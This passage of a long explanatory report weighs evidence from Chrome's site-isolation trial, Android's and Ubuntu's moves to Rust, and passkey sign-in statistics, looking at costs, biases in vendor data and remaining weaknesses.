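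The delays are small in absolute terms. The largest percentage increase for navigations in general amounted to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, somebody who opens 100 pages a day would wait one extra second in total.

Going back or forward was the exception, with 50 milliseconds added to a page that used to appear in 177. Typing was barely affected.

### Where the extra cost went

Chrome would have been noticeably heavier if the engineers had only split the processes. Three optimizations account for much of the difference.

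The first is sharing processes within a site. The security rule forbids putting two sites in one process, but two tabs from the same site can share one. An embedded frame joins an existing process for its site if one exists. Full pages share only once the number of processes passes a limit that depends on the machine, because several heavy pages in one process slow each other down. At the 99th percentile, users had 41.9 different sites open and 52.7 processes running. Without any sharing, they would have needed up to 79.7 processes. The drawback is that when one frame crashes, other frames from its site can crash too.

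Chrome also keeps a spare renderer process ready for the next site the user visits. Without the spare, first content would have appeared 5.1% later at the 25th percentile, compared with 2.25% later with it. For back and forward navigations, the delay would have been 40.7%, compared with 28.3%. The spare uses memory, so Chrome doesn't keep one on machines that are short of it.

When no spare process is available, Chrome starts a new one while it waits for the website to reply. Isolation raised the share of navigations that switch process from 5.73% to 56.0%, but most of them involve a wait for the network anyway. Going back is slower because the browser often has the previous page stored on the computer, so there is no network wait during which the new process can start.

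These savings depend on how people browse, and a laboratory benchmark missed most of them. Reis and colleagues loaded 11 popular pages one at a time, each in a single tab, using recorded network traffic. Memory rose by 89% on wowprogress.com, a gaming site that needed ten processes. It rose by 5% on amazon.com and 31% on seatguru.com, although both needed five processes, because Amazon's page used more memory to begin with. Even google.com, which needed no extra process for its content, used 4% more memory because of a spare process.

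The benchmark greatly overstated the extra memory that isolation needs because it used a single tab, which has no other tabs to share processes with. The median user in the trial had four tabs open. The benchmark also failed to show the delay that isolation causes. Most pages appeared sooner with isolation than without it, because replayed traffic made the network almost instant and gave the spare process a larger effect than it has in real use.

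### The limits of a vendor's own trial

Google ran the trial, chose what to measure and decided what to publish. It released the script for the 11-page benchmark, so outsiders can repeat the benchmark, but only a browser maker can repeat the comparison on real users. The results exclude people on Macs and Linux, and anyone who had turned reporting off.

The trial measured the software and did not ask users whether Chrome felt slower. The two groups loaded similar numbers of pages, and at the 99th percentile people with isolation had at most 1.5% fewer tabs open, which is some indirect evidence that they did not change their habits. But distributions can hide a badly affected minority. An extra 75 MB can make a computer that has run out of memory very slow, though it makes no difference to one with memory to spare, and the published percentiles do not separate the two.

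Chrome 69 also lacked some checks in the final design, so the trial could not measure their effect on performance. According to Chromium, the full defence against hijacked renderers arrived in version 77. Chrome also drops other, slower defences when isolation is on. If the control group still had them, the trial measured the net effect of adding isolation and removing those defences.

A trial of this kind is even less useful for measuring the benefit. This one did not count data thefts in either group, and they would probably have been too rare to compare. The evidence on protection comes from bug reports. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy. Site isolation blocks this class of bug by design, within its limits. Reports of such bugs fell from nine in the six months before launch to two in the six months after.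 The numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other targets once these bugs became less useful.

Some of those other targets remained open. Images and video from other sites still enter a page's process, and 14 bugs allowed attackers to steal them. Isolation also has bugs of its own. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-15131* (2026) reproduces a July record of a flaw that could let a specially made page bypass site isolation in Chrome. The vendor's work continued after launch, and *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) describes engineers using Rust, a memory-safe language, to rewrite the code that checks renderers' requests.

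### Compromises with the existing web

Chrome could have isolated pages more strictly by giving every origin its own process, but many websites would have stopped working. A feature named document.domain let pages from different origins on the same site act as if they shared one. A page at mail.example.com and another at calendar.example.com could both set it to example.com and then read and change each other's contents directly. Pages in separate processes cannot do that. Up to 13.4% of page loads changed their origin in this way, so Chrome separated sites instead of origins. As a result, an attacker who takes over a forgotten subdomain may be able to reach the rest of the site's pages.

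That reason has since weakened, because Chrome now ignores changes to document.domain unless a website asks it not to (Chromium, *Process Model and Site Isolation*). The remaining obstacle is the number of processes. *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) reports an experiment that isolated origins only on higher-end devices.

Filtering responses involved a similar compromise. Every file arrives with a label that gives its type, but many servers label JavaScript as HTML. If Chrome had relied on the labels alone, it would have blocked 20% of responses and broken many pages. Chrome therefore also checks the start of the file, which is called content sniffing. It blocks a file labelled as HTML only if the file also begins like HTML. Sniffing brought the share of blocked responses below 1%, and most of those blocks have no visible effect. When a file could be either HTML or a script,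 Chrome lets it through, so some private data remains exposed until the site's owner labels it correctly.

Isolation caused a little trouble for website developers. Some had written pages that resized a frame and immediately sent it a message, assuming the frame would already have its new size. When the frame ran in another process, the message could arrive before the size was updated. Few pages depended on this, and Google told their developers how to fix them. In several months of monitoring, the team received around 20 reports of bugs in its own implementation, none serious enough to make it turn isolation off.

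Google had also limited the damage from mistakes by launching in stages. It first separated web pages from browser extensions, which affected about 1% of page loads. It then let companies choose sites to isolate, and those companies reported at least 24 problems before the general launch.

### Why earlier research browsers did not spread

The idea of separating websites by process predated Chrome's site isolation. The research browsers SubOS (2001), Tahoma (2006), OP (2008), IBOS (2010), OP2 (2011) and Microsoft's Gazelle all isolated parts of the web from each other, and several put frames in separate processes.

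Earlier research browsers differed from Chrome mainly in how much of the web they could display. Gazelle, OP and IBOS separated origins, which broke pages that used document.domain. Tahoma required a special file describing each web application. SubOS separated pages by full web address, so two pages of the same website could be isolated from each other. OP2 and IBOS checked the contents of files, but their check would have blocked genuine scripts that began with an HTML comment.

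This account comes from Reis and colleagues, who had an interest in showing what was new about their own browser, but the faults they list are specific. Such faults matter little in a prototype, but users of a product will go back to their old browser if the new one fails on one page in ten, however secure it is. The earlier researchers had shown that isolation was possible, and Chrome's developers spent most of their five years making it work with pages that nobody was going to rewrite.

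Other researchers proposed turning off risky JavaScript features except on sites where a policy marked them as safe. Users or third parties would have had to write those policies, and site isolation avoided that work.

### Getting precise timers back

Before isolation was ready, browser makers tried two other defences against Spectre, and both imposed costs of their own.

One defence was to take away accurate clocks, since the attack depends on measuring tiny differences in time. The main browsers rounded their timers to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond and added random variation. They also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets parts of a program share memory, because a script can use it to build its own clock. Disabling it disrupted legitimate applications, including the design program AutoCAD. The defence was also unreliable, because there are many other ways to build a clock, and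 an attacker can repeat the attack until the time difference is large enough for a coarse clock to detect.

The other approach was to change the browser's compiler, which turns JavaScript into instructions for the processor, so that the processor could not read forbidden memory while executing instructions ahead of time. This slowed some workloads by up to 15%. Researchers also kept finding new variants of the attack, and Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that it could not keep up with them.

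Site isolation keeps other sites' data out of the process that an attacker can read, so it works whether or not the attacker has a precise timer. Chrome therefore restored precise timers and SharedArrayBuffer on desktops and removed the compiler defences. Users gained some speed and function from these changes, which partly offset the extra 9–13% of memory that isolation used.

Some of that function now requires extra work from website owners, though users do not see it. Chromium requires a website to send two special headers before it can use SharedArrayBuffer, and everything the page loads from elsewhere must come with permission to share the page's process. These rules exist because some browsers still lack isolation and some files from other sites still enter the page's process.

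Spectre is still a threat. Site isolation relies on the processor and operating system to keep processes apart, and it doesn't protect secrets that are still in the attacker's process. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) lists recent attacks that read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome on Apple's M2 and M3 chips.

### Phones

Phones have less memory than desktops, and their operating systems close background processes to save it. A new frame therefore has fewer existing processes to join, so sharing processes offsets less of isolation's overhead. Browser makers have responded by isolating only some sites, or none.

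| Browser and device | Sites with their own process |
|---|---|
| Chrome on desktop | All |
| Chrome on Android, under about 2 GB of memory | None |
| Chrome on Android, about 2 GB or more | Those where the user logs in or submits a form, and some others |
| Chrome on Android, 4 GB or more, with Advanced Protection on | All |
| Chrome on iPhone | None |
| Firefox on desktop | All |
| Firefox on Android, ordinary release | None by default, as of August 2026 |

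Chrome 77 brought partial isolation to Android, increasing memory use by 3–5%. Isolating only sites with personal data is sensible, since an attacker gains little from other pages, but it relies on Chrome to recognise which sites have that data. Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* describes the stricter setting, which is meant for people such as journalists and elected officials, who have to turn it on themselves. Bawa reports another experiment, which isolated every site in the test version of Chrome for Android.

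Chrome on the iPhone uses Apple's browser engine, WebKit, which did not support site isolation when Chromium described it. Apple is developing the feature. Suzuki (2026) reported to WebKit's bug tracker in February that, with isolation on, the back button could act on an embedded frame instead of the whole page.

Firefox had run into much the same problem. Mozilla introduced its version of site isolation, Fission, on desktops in 2021. Shortly before that launch, alice0775 described a fault that appeared almost every time in *Browser back goes to wrong page if Fission is enabled*, and Mozilla treated it as a reason to hold the release. The back button is difficult to handle because one step in a tab's history can involve frames from several sites, each perhaps with a half-filled form. The browser has to restore each frame in the right place without giving its data to the wrong process.

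Reports differ on whether Fission is enabled in Firefox for Android. Mozilla announced on 13 January, in *147.0 Firefox for Android Release* (2026), that the browser now had the same site isolation safeguards as the desktop version. A user on the Privacy Guides forum checked version 147.0.1 and found Fission "Enabled by default". But on 4 August Mozilla (2026) wrote that isolation of web content was off in the release version.

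A contributor's answer in Mozilla Support's *Site-isolation on Android* says that version 147 of Firefox for Android isolated only "high value" sites and that Mozilla turned this isolation off in 147.0.2 because of bugs. The notes for that update, Mozilla's *147.0.2 Firefox for Android Release* (2026), do not mention the change, but they list a fix for back navigation that sometimes loaded the wrong page. Mozilla's August post says that Firefox on Android has kept the Fission architecture since version 147. A settings page could therefore show Fission as enabled while the browser put different sites in the same process.

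Mozilla invited users of the release version to try partial isolation as an experiment and said it aimed to make isolation the default. One user with an Honor 50 Lite phone complained that the browser had become much slower and drained the battery. Another wrote on 6 November that the option had disappeared. Mozilla's *161.0 Firefox for Android Release* (2026), dated 24 November, lists no change to site isolation.

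## Production records of memory-safe languages

Site isolation limits what an attacker gains from a bug in the code that displays web pages. Many such bugs are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. *Secure by Design* (2024), a paper from Google, dates the first report of these errors to 1972. Programmers can prevent most of them by using a memory-safe language. The fullest evidence on the drawbacks of switching comes from Google's records, dating back to 2019, of its phone operating system, Android.

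### Reading past the end of a buffer

Suppose a server lets anyone test a connection by sending a short message, which the server stores in a buffer (a stretch of memory set aside for data) and sends back. Somebody sends "bird" but states that the message is 500 letters long. If the server's program is written in C and doesn't check that length, it copies 500 bytes starting at the "b". The first four are the message, and the other 496 are whatever lies next to it in memory, perhaps another customer's password. Heartbleed, the bug that made many sites replace their certificates in 2014, worked this way. C and its descendant C++ leave it to the programmer to compare the stated length with the actual one.

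Another common error is use after free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then uses it again through an old pointer (a stored address). By then, the memory may hold other data.

| Technique | How it works | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time bounds check | Compares each position with the buffer's length before reading or writing | Access past the end | A little time per check; the program may crash when a check fails |
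| Garbage collection | Finds memory the running program can no longer reach, and frees it | Use after free | Extra memory and processor time, sometimes pauses |
| Ownership rules | The compiler rejects code that could use data after the program frees it | Use after free | Programmers' effort; almost nothing while the program runs |

Java and Kotlin combine bounds checks with garbage collection (Java's sandbox for untrusted programs was a separate protection). Rust combines bounds checks with ownership. Every piece of data in a Rust program has one owner, and the program frees the data when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the data, with either several readers or one writer at a time. If a borrower could outlast the owner, the compiler rejects the program and the programmer has to reorganise it.

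Vander Stoep (2025) explains in *Rust in Android* that Google needed Rust, even though Android already used Java and Kotlin, because the lower layers of an operating system need direct control of the machine and predictable timing. Those needs had previously required using C or C++. The Android Open Source Project describes Rust's speed as similar to that of C and C++.

### Android's figures

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. That year, memory-safety errors accounted for 223 of Android's vulnerabilities, or 76% (The Hacker News, 2025). Google (2024) put the share at 24% in 2024 and projected 36 such vulnerabilities for the full year, based on the 27 known by September. The share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

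The fall in the memory-safety share slightly overstates the improvement. The percentages imply that other vulnerabilities rose from roughly 70 in 2019 to 114 in 2024, which would have lowered the share somewhat even if the number of memory errors had stayed the same. The drop in memory errors from 223 to 36 is stronger evidence, particularly since Google considers them more severe than other vulnerabilities and easier to exploit remotely.

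Android's vulnerability totals may have changed since 2024. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than the roughly 150 that Google's figures imply for all of 2024. The two counts may cover different components, and the November total does not separate out memory errors.

Android's Rust code has had almost no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Google (2022) had found none in 1.5 million lines. By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and developers had found one potential vulnerability, which they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million lines historically for Android's C and C++ code.

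The gap is too large to be chance, even though an estimate based on one vulnerability is rough. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one extends to about 5.6, or 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The Rust code is new, but that cannot explain the gap either. If its bugs take 2.5 years to find on average, as Google assumes for vulnerabilities in general, about 55% of those in two-year-old code should have been found already.

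Google also compared how much work Rust and C++ make for developers. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it. Developers rolled back (withdrew) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep concludes that the safer way of working has also become faster.

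### Why old code can stay in C

Android still consisted mostly of unsafe code in 2024. Its memory errors fell anyway because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and people gradually find and fix them. If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average, the fraction that remains after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/λ).

At Google's average vulnerability lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or 13.5%, of its original vulnerabilities left, a 7.4-fold reduction from new code. An outside study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which give a 3.4-fold reduction.

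A project that adds 100 memory errors a year, with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, has about 250 at any time. If its developers write all new code in a safe language from now on, about 34 will remain after five years, even if they rewrite none of the old code. Google simulated a slower change, in which new code took ten years to move to safe languages and the codebase doubled every six years. In the simulation, vulnerabilities fell even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

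By the same reasoning, rewriting old code is a poor use of effort. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Google's conclusion that a rewrite brings less benefit as code ages. But that conclusion depends on people continuing to look for bugs in the old code and on the fixes reaching users' phones.

### Comparisons without random assignment

Android's programmers and components were not randomly assigned to languages, unlike the users in Google's trial of site isolation. A team starting a component in Rust can design it cleanly, while someone changing C++ often has to work around old decisions. This could explain some of the difference in rollbacks and review time. Vander Stoep restricted the comparison to Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, which reduces differences in skill but not differences between components. These differences are much less likely to explain a thousandfold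 gap in vulnerabilities.

Google was also improving its C and C++ during these years, and acknowledges that this may be why the decline was steeper than in the simulation. It had an interest in the result because it had promoted Rust and given $1 million to the Rust Foundation. Its charts of review time and rollbacks have no units, so outsiders cannot recalculate the differences.

### What developers still pay

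Programmers have to learn Rust's ownership rules. Rust code reviews became markedly faster between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's growing experience. If so, reviews on earlier projects were slower partly because the team was still learning.

Some code also has to bypass the compiler's checks, for example to control hardware or call a function written in C. Rust programmers put this code in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust. If those 200,000 lines were as faulty as C, they would contain around 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google has found only one in all its Rust code. It was a write past the end of a buffer in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large buffers with memory that the program cannot access, so the error would have crashed the program instead of letting an attacker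 exploit it. Google therefore still needs its older defences, and not every Android phone uses Scudo.

Connecting Rust to old code also takes work. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes adding a Rust component to the modem software of the Pixel 10 phone to read replies from the domain name system. The component added 371 kilobytes and brought in more than 30 outside libraries. It also accidentally replaced the modem's fast routines for copying and filling memory, which worsened performance and power use in tests. This would have shortened phone owners' battery life if it had shipped, but the engineers fixed it with one line of script.

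### Ubuntu's rewritten commands

Most Android users could not have noticed the change of language, but Ubuntu users noticed a similar change. In Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, Canonical, the company behind this version of Linux, replaced most of the GNU core utilities with a Rust rewrite called uutils. The GNU utilities are small, decades-old C programs for everyday tasks such as copying files, and many scripts depend on their exact behavior.

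In Ubuntu 25.10, an option of the Rust version of the `date` command showed the current time instead of when a file last changed. Ubuntu used that option to calculate how long ago it had last installed updates, so the result was always zero and automatic upgrades never ran (Rainer-Harbach, 2025, *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug*). Because the fix could not arrive automatically on those machines, Klode (2025), in *Enabling updates on Ubuntu 25.10 systems*, told their owners to install it by hand. The bug also disrupted a user's automatic backups, according to It's FOSS's *Bug in Coreutils Rust Implementation Briefly Downed Ubuntu 25.10's Automatic Upgrade System*.

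Canonical then hired the security firm Zellic to audit the rewrite. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues, 44 of which received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the auditors' severity ratings for the first 73 issues, seven of which they rated critical.

corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, by a Rust consultancy, goes through the 44 and finds no memory-safety errors among them. The largest group were races. A command with administrator rights would delete a file and then create a new one under the same name. Between the two steps, an attacker could put a link there that led to the system's password file, which the command would overwrite. The compiler has no objection, because every memory access is valid. Other bugs were differences from GNU. `kill -1` should ask for the number of a process to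 signal, but the rewrite sent a stop signal to every process it could reach.

GNU's programs still have memory errors after 40 years, including a read past the end of a buffer in 2025. As far as the audit showed, Rust prevented the errors it was meant to prevent, but the rewrite lost some of the fixes and behaviors that the C programs had accumulated. Google avoided most of these problems by using Rust for new components, whose quirks nobody relied on yet.

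Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, which copy, move and delete files, in Ubuntu 26.04 because of the race conditions. In *uutils coreutils CVEs*, Funk (2026) found three of the disclosed vulnerabilities still present in a fully updated copy of that release. Funk, who helps maintain the GNU programs, cautioned that this assessment might overstate the danger, but included commands that reproduce the faults. Ordinary scripts also broke. In *Date command behaviour different between 24.04 and 26.04*, Gérald showed that the same `date` command printed 11 digits on Ubuntu 24.04 and 19 on 26.04.

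In July 2026 the Rust `cp` returned and immediately broke the process that builds Ubuntu's installation images. *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* (Rudra, 2026) reports that after a quick fix, all three commands moved to Rust for Ubuntu 26.10, though users can still install the GNU set. By November, uutils passed 96% of GNU's compatibility tests, according to *Rust Coreutils 0.13 Reaches 96% GNU Compatibility* (Linuxiac, 2026).

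### Automatic translation from C

Software that translates C into Rust could make rewriting much cheaper. Sim (2026) explains in *ENCRUST* that earlier tools either produced Rust that was unsafe throughout or translated one function at a time and missed mismatches between functions. Sim's system substantially reduced the unsafe code in translations of 15 programs and libraries, totalling 197,706 lines, and all the translations still passed their tests. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) describes how a US defence research programme judges such tools on safety, correct behaviour, speed and readability.

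*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of translating six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in languages such as JavaScript. Each had 6,000 to 23,000 lines of code. AI agents first removed features from the C program until it could do almost nothing, and translated what was left. They then restored the features one at a time in Rust, testing after each step.

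Each translation cost between $460 and $1,780 and took 28 to 90 hours. A person had to intervene one to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time, so supervision took less than an hour. That time does not include preparing the tests, some of which the researchers had to add themselves. For one interpreter, they put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the C code before translating it, and the memory errors among them disappeared in the Rust version.

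At these prices, a company could afford to translate old code that it would leave alone if it followed Google's argument. Making the translated code behave correctly is harder. All six translations passed every test the agents had seen, but only 62–92% of the tests the researchers had withheld. Ubuntu's `date` fault was also a difference in behaviour between the original and the new version, and it stopped security updates. Most of the translated interpreters also ran slower than the originals, typically taking 1.28 to 1.51 times as long, so migration would leave users with slower software.

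## Sign-in records and user studies of passkeys

Signing in always involves the user, because the service has to identify them, whereas Android's developers could change programming languages without phone owners noticing. A passkey replaces the password with a key pair that the user's device creates and manages, so the user only has to unlock the device. The FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) Alliance, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, promotes passkeys and publishes much of the data on them. Its members can time millions of sign-ins, but their records contain less information about people who never set up a passkey or who lost the phone that held it.

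### How a passkey works

Websites and browsers handle passkeys through a standard called WebAuthn, short for Web Authentication. A customer of a bank at bank.example would register a passkey like this:

1. The bank's site sends the browser its domain name and a challenge, which is a long random number.
2. The browser checks that the domain name matches the page it has open.
3. The customer unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the device creates a key pair for this account only.
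4. The device stores the private key under the bank's domain name and sends the public key to the bank.

At the next sign-in, the bank sends a new challenge. The browser looks for a passkey stored under the open page's domain, and the customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, which never reaches the bank. The device signs the challenge along with a record of the web address. The bank checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge and address are correct. A thief who steals the bank's file of public keys cannot use it to test password guesses.

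A criminal might set up a copy of the bank's site at a similar address. A customer who uses a password and a texted code can type both into the fake page, and the criminal can enter them on the real site seconds later. With a passkey, the browser looks for one saved under the fake site's domain and finds none. Even if the fake site forwards a challenge from the real bank, the browser will not use the bank's passkey on another domain. Microsoft (2026) calls passkey sign-in "phishing-resistant". The user no longer has to check the web address. Passkeys do not protect against malicious software on the customer's device or theft of the cookie that keeps a browser signed in.

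### What each method asks of the user

Hardware security keys offered the same protection before passkeys. They are small devices that hold private keys and connect to a computer or phone by USB or by tapping. Users have to buy them, carry them and keep a spare.

| Task | Password and code | Hardware key | Synced passkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Choose a password; link a phone or an app | Buy one or two keys; register each with every account | Accept an invitation and unlock the device, once per account |
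| Signing in | Enter the password, then find and enter the code | Find the key, connect it and touch it, sometimes with a PIN | Unlock the device |
| Spotting a fake site | User checks the address | Browser and key check it | Browser and device check it |
| After losing the device | Password still works; codes may need setting up again | Use the spare; register a replacement with every account | Sign in to the cloud account that holds the copies |

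A provider such as Apple, Google or a password manager copies a synced passkey to the user's other devices. A device-bound passkey stays on the device that created it, such as a hardware key.

### Speed and success

Android Police reports Google's average sign-in times for March and April 2023, and TechSpot's *Passkeys reach 15 billion accounts but fall short of expectations so far* gives Google's success rates. Microsoft published its success rates after adding passkeys to its consumer accounts in 2024, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quotes Microsoft's sign-in times. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) combines confidential figures from nine companies, including Google and Microsoft, that had offered passkeys for one to three years.

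| Records | Success with passkeys | Success with other methods | Time with passkeys | Time with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 63.8% | 13.8% (passwords) | 14.9 s | 30.4 s (passwords) |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 98% | 32% (passwords) | 8 s | 69 s (password and second factor) |
| Nine companies, 2025 | 93% | 63% (everything else) | 8.5 s | 31.2 s (traditional multi-factor sign-in) |

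Passkeys do better in every row, but the rows measure different things. The gap between Google's 63.8% and Microsoft's 98% probably has more to do with what each company counted as an attempt, since both used the same standard. The 63% in the Index includes one-time codes and buttons such as "Sign in with Google", so it is not a password rate. A FIDO Alliance case study of Microsoft gives slightly different figures for the company, 95% and 30%.

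Microsoft doesn't define a failed attempt. Some failures must come from people who forgot their passwords, but others could come from criminals guessing. The company blocks 7,000 password attacks a second, and any included in the count would make passwords look harder to use than they are. The averages also combine people who type their passwords with people whose browsers fill them in.

### How self-selection flatters the figures

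Passkey success rates cover only people who have a passkey. *Passkey Authentication Success Rate* (2026), a benchmark from the passkey software company Corbado, defines its measure as how reliably existing passkeys lead to completed sign-ins. This excludes anyone who declined to create a passkey or whose old phone could not store one.

In an invented example, half of a service's users are confident with technology and sign in successfully 90% of the time with a password and 98% with a passkey. The other half succeed 40% of the time with a password and would succeed 70% of the time with a passkey. If only the confident half enrol, the service will record success rates of 98% for passkeys and 40% for passwords, a difference of 58 percentage points. The real benefit of passkeys would be 8 points for the first group and 30 for the second, or 19 on average.

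A service could avoid the problem by inviting a random half of its users and comparing everyone it invited with everyone it did not, whether or not they enrolled. Google tested site isolation in much the same way. Microsoft's published experiments mostly concern how to get people to enrol. About 25% of users who saw an invitation engaged with it, five times what the company had expected, and 99% of those who started registration finished it. Fewer than 1% of enrolments came from people who found the option in their account settings. About 27% of users clicked on an invitation that promised faster sign-in, and about 24% clicked on one that promised better security.

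These results support Herley's expectation that few people will seek out an optional protection. The invitation is a small inconvenience for users who are not interested, because Microsoft lets them skip it but never turn it off permanently.

Microsoft then redesigned its sign-in page to offer a passkey first to users who had one and invite the rest to create one. Passkey use rose by 987%, while password use fell by 10%. If every additional passkey sign-in replaced a password sign-in, passkey sign-ins were only about 1% as common as password sign-ins before the change, so the 10% is the more informative figure. Microsoft (2025) later put the reduction in password use at over 20%, but some users may have switched to one-time codes, which the new page also offered ahead of passwords.

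### Accounts, people and sign-ins

In the nine companies' records, 93% of accounts could have had a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. If the other 74% of sign-ins took the 31.2 seconds that the Index gives for multi-factor methods, the average sign-in would take 25.3 seconds, which is 19% less than if nobody used passkeys. The Index reports that a single sign-in with a passkey takes 73% less time.

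A large number of accounts can conceal very light use. In 2024, Google's *Passkeys, Cross-Account Protection and new ways we're protecting your accounts* announced more than 1 billion sign-ins across over 400 million accounts, or about 2.5 per account since launch. Use has since grown a great deal. Microsoft wrote in May 2026 that hundreds of millions of people signed in to its consumer services with passkeys every day. The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimates from public and internal data that 5 billion passkeys are in use worldwide, though one person may have dozens.

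The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts and 49% used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. Figures for individual sites are lower in logs from Dashlane, a password manager. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports that passkeys made up 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay in the year to June 2026. Of Dashlane's users, 57% stored at least one passkey, up from 40% a year earlier.

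The survey and the logs can both be right, since someone with one passkey and 80 passwords counts in the survey as having enabled passkeys. But the survey probably overstates use. It took place online, among people who regularly log in to websites, and its margin of error of 0.9 points covers only chance variation in who answered. Some respondents may also have confused passkeys with unlocking an app by fingerprint. Microsoft found that users did not always know the word "passkey", though they generally understood "face, fingerprint, or PIN". Dashlane's figures probably understate use, because its customers already have software that fills in passwords, so a passkey saves them less effort.

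Workplaces show the same gap. In a parallel survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, 68% said they had deployed passkeys, were deploying them or were running a pilot. Only 30% said employees mostly signed in with a passkey, while 57% named a method that criminals can phish. Unfamiliarity does not seem to be the main reason. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by Yubico, which makes hardware keys, and Okta, which sells sign-in services. It found that 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43% still logged in to work with passwords.

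In the workplace survey, 35% of the 945 organisations using passkeys said they had seen fewer requests for password resets. The FIDO Alliance's summary lists this as "35% reductions in helpdesk costs", but the survey did not measure how much any organisation saved.

### What sign-in logs miss

A sign-in log records a quick success when the passkey is on the device the user is holding. If someone buys a laptop, cannot find the passkey there and goes back to a password, the service records a password sign-in, perhaps a successful one, so the problem with the passkey doesn't lower the passkey success rate.

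The evidence on these harder cases, which comes from security agencies, employers and analysts, is less favourable. In January 2025 the NCSC agreed that passkeys were safer and easier than passwords, but still recommended using a password with an extra safeguard. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Backs Passkeys, Hailing a New Era of Sign-in* reports that the agency's objections centred on inconsistency, including the several "flavours" of passkey. A user who has learned where one phone stores its passkeys may find that a work computer stores them differently.

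Employers have similar worries. Among 1,258 organisations that reported technical or recovery problems, 39% named shared devices, such as a terminal that several nurses or shop assistants use in turn. Anyone who can unlock a device can use the passkeys on it, which doesn't suit a shared till. A third of the 1,258 named account recovery. Yet 89% of all the organisations surveyed were confident that they could restore access for an employee who lost a passkey. The most common reason they gave was a secure recovery process run by an administrator, which most households do not have. The survey did not test how many people get back into their accounts.

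The NCSC has since changed its advice. In *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*, it recommends passkeys wherever a service supports them. It announced the decision in April 2026 and based it on its own technical and social research and on talks with the industry. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency had also seen passkeys succeed in the National Health Service.

### What syncing solved and what it gave up

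Losing a device-bound passkey is a serious problem for anyone without a spare. Someone who loses a phone with device-bound passkeys for 50 accounts would need more than eight hours to recover the accounts at ten minutes each. With synced passkeys, the person can get them all back by signing in to one cloud account on a new phone. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025), a comparative analysis, notes that many users are unwilling to adopt device-bound passkeys and that syncing led more online services to offer passkeys.

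The analysis also supports critics who say that synced passkeys are less secure, though it found that the risk varies widely with how people and providers handle them. Someone who breaks into a cloud account cannot get a private key that never leaves a chip, but if the provider syncs keys between devices, that account can give the attacker access to every site at once. The analysis stresses strong sign-in for the provider account, caution when sharing passkeys with other people, and secure backups.

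Recovery is not guaranteed either. Microsoft tells customers who lose a device that their passkeys will be "ready and waiting" on the next one, but according to the analysis, that depends on whether the user has set up syncing on several devices or the provider keeps a backup. Someone whose only device is a phone may also need a password or a texted code to get back into the cloud account, and attackers can steal those through a fake site. The analysis left open whether ordinary users understand this and proposed studying it later.

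Syncing also ties users to a provider. Someone who moves from an iPhone to an Android phone may have to create a new passkey at every site, unless they kept the old ones in a password manager that works on both. The FIDO Alliance published draft specifications for secure transfers between providers in October 2024, and Apple added transfers between participating apps to iOS 26 in 2025. Easier transfers would weaken the tie, but they also give thieves another way to steal passkeys. In the workplace survey, 39% of the organisations with technical concerns worried that employees could export synced passkeys, the same share that worried about shared devices.

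### The password that stays behind

Adding a passkey does not protect an account from phishing if the old password still opens it, because a fake site can ask for the password instead. Microsoft acknowledges this and aims to remove passwords. Its new accounts have had no password by default since 2025, and millions of existing users had already deleted theirs by then. But a passwordless account is not necessarily phishing-resistant, since a criminal can relay an emailed code as easily as a password.

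Services keep these fallbacks because some customers would otherwise be locked out. Removing them would make passkeys safer, but would mostly harm people who have lost a device, share one or never understood the invitation. Few companies have tried it. Muncaster reports that LY Corporation, one of the nine companies in the Index, has given Yahoo Japan's users until spring 2027 to adopt passkeys. Its records after that date will include people who would never have chosen a passkey, so they should give a better idea of how well passkeys work for such people.

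## Laboratory tests of encryption, from PGP to messaging apps

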